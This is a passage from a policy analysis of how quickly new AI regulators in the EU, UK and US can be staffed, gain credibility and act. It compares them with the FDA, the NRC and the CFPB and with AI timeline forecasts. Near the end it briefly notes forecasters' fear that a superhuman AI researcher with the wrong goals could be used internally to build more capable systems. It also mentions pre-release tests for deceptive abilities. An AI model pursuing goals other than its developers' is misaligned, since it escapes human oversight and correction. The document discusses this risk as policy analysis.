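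There seems to be no comparable average for the European Commission. Transformer reported in 2025 that hiring at the AI Office took several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

### What the jobs pay

AI Office job advertisements in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000. The UK's AI Security Institute pays more, according to two of its advertisements from summer 2026, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* and *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*. Transformer reported that technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn seven figures, and in some cases hundreds of millions of dollars.

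| Employer | Annual pay | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, 2025 | Not stated in euros | $55,000 to $120,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | £65,000 to £145,000 | About $87,000 to $193,000 |
| Top AI companies, 2025 | Total packages, often including shares | Often more than $1 million |

EU staff pay very little tax, so the gap in take-home pay between the two public bodies is smaller than the gap in gross salaries. But an engineer at the top of the British pay scale still earns less than a fifth of a million-dollar pay package.

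The British institute pays higher salaries by adding a "technical allowance" to civil service pay. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The pension contribution of about 29% applies only to the base salary. The institute places these jobs outside the government's normal pay framework for digital staff because they require deep knowledge of advanced AI.

No government matches what AI companies pay, so agencies have to find people who will accept a large pay cut. Britain's AI Security Institute advertises early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, freedom to publish and a direct line to the prime minister's office. This has attracted some senior people, including Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind for the institute.

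American personnel chiefs also consider pay the main problem. In the survey for the CHCO Council's *2025 Report to Congress* (2026), 76% named uncompetitive pay as one of the three biggest barriers to hiring digital specialists, a group that includes AI experts. The next most common answer, too little recruiting effort, got 36%. The survey covers a few dozen officials at most, but the results were similar the year before.

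### Who is allowed to apply

The AI Office can hire only EU citizens. This excludes most of the world's AI researchers, including British ones, although London is one of Europe's main centres for AI research.

The Commission is also under pressure to employ people from all 27 member states, which has slowed the AI Office's hiring and reduced the number of people it can choose from. András Baneth, a consultant who studies EU staffing, told Transformer that he didn't think the pressure came from a formal rule, and attributed it to an unspoken political wish for diverse perspectives.

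Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the European think tank Interface, thinks the AI Office would struggle to recruit even if it had more posts to offer, because few AI experts are EU citizens. Those in demand often move to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities such as Paris, Amsterdam or London to Brussels.

Most US federal jobs are also open only to American citizens. The British institute says it may be able to hire people of any nationality, but they need a security clearance, and to get one they should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. Its openness therefore probably helps most in recruiting foreigners who already work in Britain, including at AI companies and universities.

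### The search for a lead scientific adviser

The Commission announced the post of lead scientific adviser in May 2024, and applications closed that December. When Transformer looked into the AI Office's hiring in autumn 2025, that post and the post of head of the safety unit were both still empty. At the end of July 2026, two days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026) named Alessandro Abate as the adviser.

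Nineteen months is about six times the American average, and the American figure also includes the time before the closing date. The Commission announced the appointment without mentioning the search, so it is unclear whether it advertised the post again. If it did, the delay would be due more to a failed first search than to a slow one. The Commission may also have chosen Abate much earlier and waited for him to become free.

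The most likely explanation is that the adviser had to know advanced AI well enough to oversee model testing, be an EU citizen and accept a public salary. Abate came from Oxford University, and the AI Office's pay is competitive with academic salaries. A senior researcher at an AI company would have had to give up far more pay.

### Higher pay and special hiring powers

The British institute is the best evidence that more flexible pay helps. It had about 90 technical staff within two years of its launch, while the AI Office struggled to fill its senior posts. But it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from pay, because the institute had other advantages. It started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, and could recruit from more countries. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed it from much of the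 usual bureaucracy.

The CFPB, which could match salaries at other financial regulators, also grew quickly. But some of its staff had transferred from those regulators, so its record doesn't show how well its pay attracted outsiders.

Direct-hire authority lets an American agency appoint a qualified applicant without ranking everyone who applied. In OPM's timetable, ranking and listing applicants takes 16 days, so the authority might save about two weeks. It does not shorten the wait between accepting an offer and starting work, which averages 46 days.

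The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the American AI testing centre, has a special power to hire critical technical experts quickly. A bill that Senator Todd Young introduced in February 2026 would extend the power to 2035, according to congress.wiki, an unofficial guide to legislation. But the centre has stayed small because it can't afford many people.

Some managers also don't use the hiring powers they have. In 2024, 26% of federal hiring managers did not know about the special hiring methods open to them, and 25% did not know about the incentives they could offer. Agencies could tell them about both at almost no cost.

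### Borrowed staff, short contracts and outside experts

Secondments are the fastest way to get experienced people. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation opened with seconded officials, and the European Central Bank relied on staff from national banking authorities. The British AI institute also takes some people on secondment, and Young's bill would let the American centre use temporary fellows from outside government. Seconded experts can keep their permanent jobs, which makes the move less risky for them, but the regulator loses their knowledge when they leave.

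The American government is also trying fixed-term jobs through its Tech Force programme, which places software engineers and data analysts in agencies for two years. A single competition produces a list of approved candidates that many agencies can hire from, so each agency avoids repeating most of the process. The Chief Human Capital Officers Council praises the programme's progress but does not say how many people the programme has hired.

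A two-year contract is short for specialist work. Someone who needed a Top Secret clearance and waited the average 205 days for it after starting would spend more than a quarter of the contract without it.

The AI Office's Scientific Panel avoids several of these problems, because an expert who declines a permanent job in Brussels may still agree to join it. But the panel can't replace staff who run tests and handle cases every day.

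### Which delays can money remove?

Governments can shorten the stages where work piles up by spending more on personnel staff to handle applications and officials to decide on clearances. American personnel chiefs named a lack of personnel staff among the three most common barriers to hiring in general.

Better recruiting would also cost little compared with the salaries. The National Audit Office found that only one British department, the tax authority, could accurately calculate its cost per hire, which was £1,538. An AI institute could spend ten times that on each recruit and still spend less than a quarter of the lowest salary on the British institute's scale.

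Higher pay would attract more of the eligible people, but it can't create new experts quickly. Public bodies also compete for the same few people, so one government's hire can leave another with fewer experts. At least two members of the AI Office moved to the British institute in 2025, while Friederike Grosse-Holz went the other way.

A larger budget cannot remove citizenship rules, residence requirements, notice periods or hiring freezes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the US tax agency expected to hire about 2,200 people to process returns for the 2026 filing season but had hired only 50 by the end of 2025. The work required far less specialised knowledge than testing AI models. A hiring freeze and a record government shutdown that autumn probably contributed to the shortfall.

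### Recruiting from the companies

The people who best understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. The AI Office hired Simon Möller from Google, and Jade Leung of the British institute used to work at OpenAI. Former employees know how developers train and test their models, which outsiders may find hard to learn from documents.

The objection to hiring from industry is that recruits may go easy on former colleagues, or on a company they hope to join later. Tech Force makes the second worry more serious because OpenAI and Meta are among its partners, and its members get an easier route into private-sector jobs when their two years end. That may be harmless for an engineer who repairs a benefits website, but much less so for one who decides whether OpenAI has broken a rule.

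Britain's Business Appointment Rules can restrict the jobs that officials take after leaving government. The Civil Service Commission now advises on applications from senior civil servants and political advisers. Its head told the responsible minister that the Commission was making progress on transparency, audit and speed (Stuart, 2026). Most of the AI institute's engineers are probably too junior for the Commission to consider, so their own department would decide on their applications.

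Strict limits on where staff can work after they leave would also make hiring harder. Someone might accept a fifth of their market pay for two years, but not if they then had to stay out of the industry for another two. A regulator could instead bar new staff from cases that involve their former employer. This is easier in banking, where there are thousands of firms, than in frontier AI, where a former OpenAI employee would have to stay out of a large share of the most important cases.

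## How does a new regulator earn credibility, and how is it lost?

A regulator that hires from the companies it oversees gains expertise, but outsiders may start to doubt its independence. The best-known theory of how people weigh such qualities is in the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power*, a 2010 history of how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. Carpenter argues that the agency's reputation has been the main source of its power and one of the limits on it.

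### Four questions and several audiences

Carpenter breaks reputation down into four sets of questions. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, quotes them in Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin*, a critical review of the book:

- **Performance:** does the agency get its decisions right?
- **Technical skill:** does it have the knowledge and methods to get them right?
- **Procedure:** does it follow the steps that law and science suggest?
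- **Morals:** does it show compassion to the people its decisions affect, and is it free of improper influence?

People want different things from a regulator. A patient with a fatal illness may want a drug approved quickly, while a judge checks whether the agency followed the rules. Most of the public cares about the result. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette, the university's newspaper, that people respect the FDA because they believe it has kept them safe and generally "gets it right" (*Peering into gearworks of FDA*, 2010).

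*A Multidimensional Reputation Barometer for Public Agencies*, a study that developed a way to measure agencies' reputations, found that people need direct contact with an agency before they can judge its qualities separately. Most people may therefore base their opinion of a new regulator on its first headlines, while the companies it deals with form a more detailed one.

Carpenter thinks a good reputation supports three kinds of power. Directive power lets an agency order a company to do something or stop doing it. Gatekeeping power, which few American agencies have, lets it keep a product off the market until it approves the product. Conceptual power lets it influence the terms and methods the field uses.

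The FDA earned much of its standing by holding up a single drug. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the FDA, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. The company withdrew its application in March 1962, after doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and that October Congress gave the FDA much stronger control over medicines. The agency had been able to keep unsafe new drugs off the market since 1938, more than 20 years before its most famous decision.

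Miller thinks guarding their reputations makes regulators too cautious. Newspapers and Congress attack the FDA if it approves a harmful drug, but hardly anyone notices when it delays a useful one. As evidence, Miller cites longer clinical trials and the rising cost of developing drugs, although both could have other causes.

He also describes a trial between 1992 and 1994 in which the FDA paid Mitre, a non-profit contractor, to review five applications to change existing approvals. Mitre's recommendations matched the FDA's own in all five. Outsiders can evidently do some of a regulator's technical work, but five cases is a very small sample, and companies might not have accepted Mitre's judgement without the FDA's backing.

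### Do firms obey a regulator they respect?

A firm has good reason to take a competent regulator seriously. Such a regulator is more likely to notice a violation, build a case that survives in court, and give instructions that make sense. It is also more likely to catch competitors that break the rules, so the firm loses less by complying.

Some of the best evidence comes from American paper mills. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) found that one extra fine cut water pollution violations across a state by about two-thirds over the following year. Nearly all of this drop came from the regulator's improved reputation, which also affected mills it had not fined. Non-monetary penalties had no detectable effect.

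Dorothy Thornton, Neil Gunningham and Robert Kagan (2005) surveyed 233 American firms for *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*. They found that 89% could recall some enforcement action against another firm, and 63% had acted on their own compliance as a result. But only 42% knew about the serious case the researchers had chosen from their industry. Most of the firms were already obeying the law, and hearing about penalties mainly reassured them that complying was not foolish.

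Both studies looked at established regulators and measured how firms react to punishment, which is only part of competence. A firm can also resist a regulator whose ability it respects. Armco Steel turned to the White House for help after losing to the EPA in court. 4chan ignored two notices from Ofcom, a regulator with two decades of experience, presumably because an American website had little to fear from a British fine.

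### Does a quick first case create credibility?

An early case mostly shows that a regulator is willing to act. The EPA showed this well when it sent notices to three cities in its second week, although the paper mill study suggests that polluters would have taken more notice of a fine. OSHA also acted quickly, but it damaged its reputation by enforcing so many petty rules in its thousands of early inspections.

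The NRC is a harder test of the idea because its first demand was both quick and technically serious. Within 11 days of opening, it ordered inspections for cracked pipes at 23 reactors. Yet four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island, the worst in the history of American nuclear power, exposed how poorly the agency was doing much of its job.

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. For more than two hours they did not realise that the reactor was losing water. About half of the core melted, but little radiation escaped.

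### What the Kemeny Commission found

President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, published that October, concluded that with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes, the NRC was "unable" to ensure an acceptable level of safety at nuclear plants.

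The NRC had missed a clear warning before the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977, operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, had also interrupted the emergency cooling. An NRC publication listed the incident as a "valve malfunction" and did not mention what the operators had done. In 1978, an NRC inspector spent about five months trying to get colleagues to look into it, then went directly to two commissioners. They took the complaint seriously, but the meeting took place only a week before the accident.

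Inspections were often superficial. Shortly before the accident, the reactor's main inspector completed an inspection by reading the company's records and interviewing its staff, without examining any equipment.

The NRC's design reviews had a similar weakness. They concentrated on parts labelled "safety-related". The relief valve that stuck open was not labelled this way because a second valve behind it could block a leak, and the second valve was not labelled this way because the relief valve was in front of it.

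The agency also made poor use of its power to punish. The commission cited an early 1979 GAO report that found the NRC had counted each continuing violation as a single violation, taken too long to impose fines, and sometimes reduced them to spare a company financial hardship.

Some of these problems went back to the Atomic Energy Commission. One NRC commissioner told the investigators that, after the split, the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The NRC also did not apply its detailed 1975 plan for safety reviews to reactors that already had construction permits, including the one that failed.

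Some of the NRC's mistakes were known before the Three Mile Island accident, not just obvious in hindsight. GAO had criticised the agency in 1978 for failing to analyse reports from operating plants, and the NRC had not corrected this. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review of eight investigations, found that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not thought most of them important. It had plenty of staff and the power to refuse a licence, so its main failure was not using what it knew.

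### What changed after the accident

Most of the main reforms came within about 18 months. In 1979 the NRC set up an office to study operating experience across all plants. That October it proposed to fine the operator of Three Mile Island $155,000, the legal maximum, according to Time's *Energy*. In June 1980 Congress raised the maximum fine for a single violation from $5,000 to $100,000.

The Kemeny Commission wanted to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the commissioners but replaced their chairman in December 1979, and from October 1980 a reorganisation gave the chairman more control over the staff. The industry set up its own institute in December 1979 to inspect plants and share lessons between them. The NRC did not license another reactor to run at full power until August 1980, 17 months after the accident.

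The NRC lost much of its credibility but kept its staff and ended up with stronger powers. Almost the opposite has happened to the CFPB since 2025.

### The CFPB since 2025

The bureau still has nearly all the legal powers that it waited two years to use, but it has almost stopped using them. In February 2025 the new Trump administration put most of its work on hold, and it then tried to dismiss up to 90% of the staff. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a report published on 1 December 2026, gives the results:

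| | Change since early 2025 |
|---|---|
| Staff | Down by 679, or almost 40%, by July 2026 |
| Examinations under way | Bureau closed 83% |
| Enforcement cases | Bureau dropped 57% |
| New enforcement cases | One, compared with between 8 and 56 a year before |

The bureau told GAO that it wanted to reduce the burden on companies and stay within its legal authority, and that the examinations and cases it ended did not fit its new priorities. Trump and other senior officials have called for the bureau to be abolished, describing it as a politicised burden on business.

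The bureau grew to more than 750 people in the 17 months after its founding, and later lost staff at about the same rate, 679 in 18 months. Its work stopped far more quickly, because its leaders could halt most of it with an order to the staff. The bureau had taken two years to prepare and bring its first public case.

The figures for lost staff probably understate the damage. The people who left retired or resigned, so the bureau did not choose whom to lose, and those with the most experience or the best job offers may have gone first. An audit described in Law360's *CFPB Audit Flags Cybersecurity Gaps Amid Staff Departures* found that the losses had made it harder for the bureau to protect its computer systems. A new director could reopen examinations within weeks but would need much longer to replace the examiners.

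### What the courts could protect

Judges have stopped the administration from making the deepest cuts. In March 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked the mass dismissals. That August an appeals court panel sided with the administration, two to one, but delayed the effect of its ruling so the bureau's union and others could ask for a rehearing. The full court then took up the case, so the dismissals stayed blocked.

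In late March 2026 the administration proposed a smaller cut, of about two-thirds. On 19 June the appeals court refused to let the administration start the cut immediately and sent the case back to the district court, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* describes the same plan as a cut of about half. The two figures would be consistent if two-thirds is measured against the staff of January 2025 and half against those who remained. The plan would leave the bureau with fewer than 600 people.

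The bureau and its union then agreed to freeze the layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director. The judge approved the agreement in July (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*).

In 2025 the administration also tried to cut off the bureau's funding, which comes from the Federal Reserve, arguing that the Fed was running at a loss and so had no earnings to pay from. Another ruling went against the administration on 28 September 2026, and by then three judges had rejected the attempt (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*).

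The courts can't restore money that Congress itself has taken away. In July 2025, Congress cut the maximum the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) can request from the Federal Reserve by almost half. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *GAO Details CFPB Reorganization Funding Cuts and Litigation* (2026), a commentary by lawyers, predicts that the lower limit will last however the staffing lawsuits end.

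In early December 2026 the bureau still had no permanent director. Mark Paoletta, its chief legal officer, had been acting director since August. Trump had nominated Brian Johnson, a former deputy director of the bureau who had since become an executive at Capital One, the target of the bureau's first public case. A Senate committee approved Johnson by 13 votes to 11 on 17 September, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). The full Senate had still not voted when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called for his confirmation in *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director* (2026).

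The bureau could not use its new powers in 2011 because it had no director. It is again without a director in 2026, which protects the remaining staff because the freeze on layoffs ends when a director takes over.

The founders of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) tried to protect it from politics. Its money did not depend on Congress's annual budget, and the president could dismiss the director only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court struck down the limit on dismissal in 2020, in *Seila Law v. CFPB*. The funding arrangement protected the bureau from a hostile budget committee, but only if the director wanted the money. Courts could stop the administration from closing an agency that Congress had created, but they could do much less to make its leaders open investigations.

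### How credible are the AI bodies?

The British AI Security Institute has the strongest technical reputation with AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly credited it with finding weaknesses in their models, which they had no legal duty to do. But outside researchers can't fully check its work because it keeps many results private.

The institute also depends on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests, which could make people question its independence. Its first published results did not name the models. There may have been good security reasons for this, but the institute also had a reason not to embarrass companies whose permission it needed for future tests.

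In the United States, Senator Ted Budd and Representative Ro Khanna both wanted the AI testing centre to publish more, and neither questioned its technical skill. The instruction to stop publishing on frontier models probably damaged the centre's standing, because outsiders can't tell whether it withholds a finding for security or political reasons.

The EU AI Office has a better reputation for procedure than for technical skill. A lawyer for model developers thought it had prepared its first requests well, while campaign groups doubted that it could check the answers. The office has not yet finished a case, so nobody can judge its results.

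None of the three has gatekeeping power, since developers can release a model without their approval. The two testing institutes cannot give orders either. They have some conceptual power, because they help decide how governments and companies measure dangerous abilities. That influence depends almost entirely on others respecting their work.

### Would a law protect them?

The EU AI Office has the firmest legal basis. Its powers come from the AI Act, which only the European Parliament and the member states' governments can change, on a proposal from the Commission. But the Commission decides how many people work there and which cases to open, so a Commission that lost interest could leave most of those powers unused.

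The British and American institutes have no founding laws, and both have been through a change of government. Britain's Labour government kept the British institute after replacing the Conservatives in July 2024. The Trump administration also kept the American centre, but has interfered much more with its leadership and publications.

The British institute has no statute, so ministers could still close it at any time. It has done well because both governments wanted it, while the CFPB had a detailed statute and still lost most of its activity. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would give the American centre a statute, but it only authorizes funding, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The bill also wouldn't stop a president from choosing a head who preferred to do very little.

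### When independence protects a bad regulator

Protection from politicians is less attractive if the regulator does its job badly. The Kemeny Commission found that the NRC's commissioners, to remain impartial, had adopted "unnecessarily stringent" limits on whom they could talk to about cases. They had also delegated most of their judicial work to boards and cut themselves off from the agency's management. Their independence left them poorly informed about their staff's work, and it took an accident, a presidential commission and Congress to force changes.

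Miller argues more broadly against trusting regulators to correct themselves, because officials benefit from larger budgets and new responsibilities whether or not the public does. On this view, a well-protected AI regulator could delay useful systems for years to avoid blame, and voters would have no easy way to stop it. Supporters of the cuts at the CFPB can also argue that an elected president is entitled to change an agency's priorities.

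But political control can distort individual decisions. Miller himself criticises an FDA commissioner for going against the agency's consensus and the data to block over-the-counter sales of a morning-after pill. He also describes a Cabinet secretary pressing for approval of a dubious female condom. A regulator that gives way in such cases soon loses the trust of companies and scientists.

After Three Mile Island, Carter and Congress changed the NRC's leadership, organisation and maximum fines, but let the agency keep deciding which reactors were safe enough to run. This suggests a reasonable division of responsibility for AI. A regulator could likewise make its own decisions about individual models while outside auditors checked its tests and overall record.

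Auditors would need a right to see the evidence, because regulators under close political control can avoid scrutiny too. The CFPB refused to meet GAO for a review of its reorganisation in 2025, citing the court cases. For the December 2026 report, it supplied some documents and written answers but did not respond to questions about its examinations of companies.

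## Could a new AI regulator be ready in time?

A government could open an AI regulator within about four months if it already had the staff and laws the regulator needed. A regulator that had to recruit specialists and wait for its powers would more likely need two years to take its first formal action. Some forecasters expect AI to outperform the best human researchers before then, which raises the question of whether a regulator is worth creating.

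### The sceptical argument

The case against trying goes like this:

1. A new regulator needs years before it can make a powerful company change what it does.
2. AI may transform research, or outperform human experts at most tasks, sooner than that.
3. A regulator that becomes effective after that point will be too late to help much.
4. People worried about AI should therefore work on technical safety instead, for example by looking for ways to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend.

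Published versions of the whole argument are hard to find, but parts of it are common. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) writes that AI is "already too fast for our institutions to keep pace today", but treats this as a reason to work out how governments could control the speed of AI development, and expects them to try.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to overtake human researchers very soon but still wants government action. In *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026), its members suggested that the United States might start with domestic rules and seek international agreement later, whereas their previous plan had put international agreement first. Some of the people most convinced that time is short therefore want regulation sooner.

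Supporters of a regulator also argue against waiting. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 article from the Council on Foreign Relations, says that unsettled design questions are "not reasons to delay". Its authors include former AI officials from the National Security Agency and NIST. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls on Congress to create an expert agency that would also deal with competition and data protection. An agency with that wider remit would probably take longer to staff.

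### How soon might AI outperform experts?

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

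Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR thought Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. But METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times the old rate. If the true figure were 1.3, the case for a sudden change would be much weaker.

The group's own forecasting model had not expected anything like this. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress so much by November. The authors have some ideas about what went wrong but no firm conclusion. They also tried several simpler methods:

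| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| The group's main model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

Several of these methods rely on recent data about Anthropic, so they are not independent. If the company's progress is unusually fast, or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, more than one of the dates will be too early.

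Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses an easier milestone, "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning an AI agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. He had earlier put the chance of reaching it by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. In November 2026 he gave a provisional 65% chance of reaching it before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

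Legg's estimate may be less close to the AI Futures Project's than it sounds, because an AI that matches most people at ordinary tasks could still be far from replacing the best researchers. In the earlier interview, he expected "full AGI", which could do things like develop new scientific theories, to come three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, that gap would put full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, though he may have shortened his estimate of the gap since.

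The forecast from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, falls in between. In 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, so by 2028 or 2029, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their "AI 2027" scenario. At that rate, AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, they thought the pace was closer to 75%.

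Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Expert forecasters and the public underestimated it the most, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that developments those leaders expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. This is a reason to take forecasts of short timelines seriously, but 18 months is a brief test, and predictions about replacing whole research teams are harder to check than predictions about test scores.

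### A law signed on 1 July 2027

Suppose the president signs a law creating an AI regulator on 1 July 2027. The table applies the pace of earlier regulators and compares each resulting date with three possible deadlines. The end of 2027 is based on the AI Futures Project's forecast, the end of 2029 on the later end of Hassabis's range, and the end of 2030 on the earliest date for full AGI in Legg's older estimate.

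| Pace | Milestone | Date | End of 2027 | End of 2029 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC (100 days) | Opens | 9 October 2027 | 3 months early | 27 months early | 39 months early |
| Median of the eight regulators from OSHA to AMLA (17 months) | First compulsory act | December 2028 | 11 months late | 13 months early | 25 months early |
| CFPB (24 months) | First public case | Mid-2029 | 18 months late | 6 months early | 18 months early |
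| EU AI Office (31 months) | First request for information | Early 2030 | 25 months late | 1 month late | 11 months early |

Matching the NRC's pace would require a new agency to receive about 2,000 trained people who already do the same job under the same law. The United States has nothing like that for AI. Its testing centre, CAISI, has perhaps 80 people and no compulsory powers. October is also only the opening date, although the NRC demanded its first inspections 11 days after it opened.

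An estimate based on the CFPB's pace assumes that the new regulator would recruit most of its specialists itself, wait a year for most of its powers and then go several months without a director. Congress could avoid some of these delays. Even at that pace, the agency would open in July 2028 and could start examining companies then, well before it announced its first case.

The AI Office's 31 months are the least fair comparison because the count starts before the AI Act was in force. Counting from entry into force would move the first request in the example to late July 2029. The Act's timetable also caused most of the delay, and Congress could choose a faster one.

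If AI overtakes human researchers by the end of 2027, only an agency with the NRC's advantages would be open in time. If it happens in February 2027, the earliest date in the AI Futures Project's table, even a regulator that started work the day the law was signed would be almost five months late. For the shortest forecasts, the date of the law matters more than how quickly the agency starts. With a deadline in late 2030, an agency moving at any of the four paces would be ready, although at the AI Office's pace it would have less than a year to do more than send letters.

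The harm from missing the deadline depends on the danger. Lifland and colleagues fear that a company will use a superhuman AI researcher with the wrong goals to build even more capable systems, and a regulator that arrived afterwards might not be able to undo the damage. But criminals could keep using AI for cyberattacks for years, and other companies would reach the leader's capabilities later. A regulator that arrived a year after the leading company's breakthrough could still help with both.

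### Ways to save time

A regulator can start hiring before it gets its legal powers. Ofcom had recruited hundreds of people before Parliament passed the online safety bill, and Britain's Digital Markets Unit opened its first investigation two weeks after its powers began. IFP argues that much of the engineering work on AI testing comes at the start, because some tests can run for years before they need major updates. A test that CAISI built in 2026 could still be useful to a regulator in 2028. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, so 100 of them would cost about $35 million a year.

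CAISI could also borrow staff from other agencies, but IFP calls such measures "piecemeal" and thinks they would not be enough for the centre to do even a limited version of its job. Hiring early would not shorten waiting periods set by law.

Congress could transfer CAISI's staff into the new regulator. Transformer reported in July 2026 that some members of Congress had considered moving the centre to the Energy, War or State department, partly because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth could conflict with safety. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict between promotion and safety before Congress split it up. The Energy Department has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A transfer would give the regulator, from its first day, people who can test models, but the regulator would still have to find investigators and enforcement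 lawyers.

Existing rules could also save time, since several states already regulate the largest AI developers. California and New York require them to publish safety frameworks, which describe how they manage serious risks, and to report critical incidents. A federal regulator could adopt these requirements immediately and check whether companies were meeting them. OSHA's trouble with the toilet seat rules it borrowed is a reason to review existing rules before enforcing them, but there are far fewer AI rules to review.

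A new regulator would need much longer to decide how safe a model has to be. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models soon reach top scores on the standard tests, testers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate can go out of date when a developer changes the model. The regulator could punish a company for hiding an incident long before it could defend a general safety limit in court.

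The regulator could act very early if Congress also let it demand information from its first day. The AI Office sent its first requests 22 days after it gained that power. An American agency that opened as fast as the NRC and then took 22 days would send its first requests on 31 October 2027, two months before the earliest deadline in the table. That is about the best case for a new body, and it depends on having staff ready who know what to ask.

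The US government has already acted faster than that without a new regulator. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that the government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. Still, these interventions show that governments can act in time, though it is harder to make such decisions consistently and on good evidence.

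### Could voluntary testing fill the gap?

Companies could let a new body test their models while Congress worked on a law. On 14 July 2026 Hassabis proposed a standards body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the American brokerage industry funds to supervise its members. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first, then a condition of selling in the United States. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal.

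The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea of a national AI regulator, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump in a private call that it was flawed. A voluntary scheme can start without Zuckerberg's agreement, but it would need his agreement to test Meta's unreleased models.

FINRA also has support that an AI body would lack. Ramzanali and Lenhart explain that it enforces laws passed by Congress and that the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees its work. They quote Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, which found "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support.

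Testing before release would also miss what Lifland and colleagues worry about most, which is a company using a superhuman AI researcher internally. The company could do this for months before selling the model, or never sell it. Even a perfect testing scheme that began tomorrow would not cover such a model unless the company chose to submit it. Any law that applies only when a model goes on sale would have the same gap.

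### Buying time

Slowing AI development would give a regulator more time to prepare. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. Companies would then have to shift some of that computing power from making models more capable to serving customers and doing safety research. In one example, a company cuts the share it uses for improving capabilities from 64% to 19%.

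Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter version, with a 15% cap from January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough and want governments to use the time to set up something more lasting. In the worked example, that delay would move the earliest deadline to the end of 2028, just after a regulator at the median pace would take its first compulsory action.

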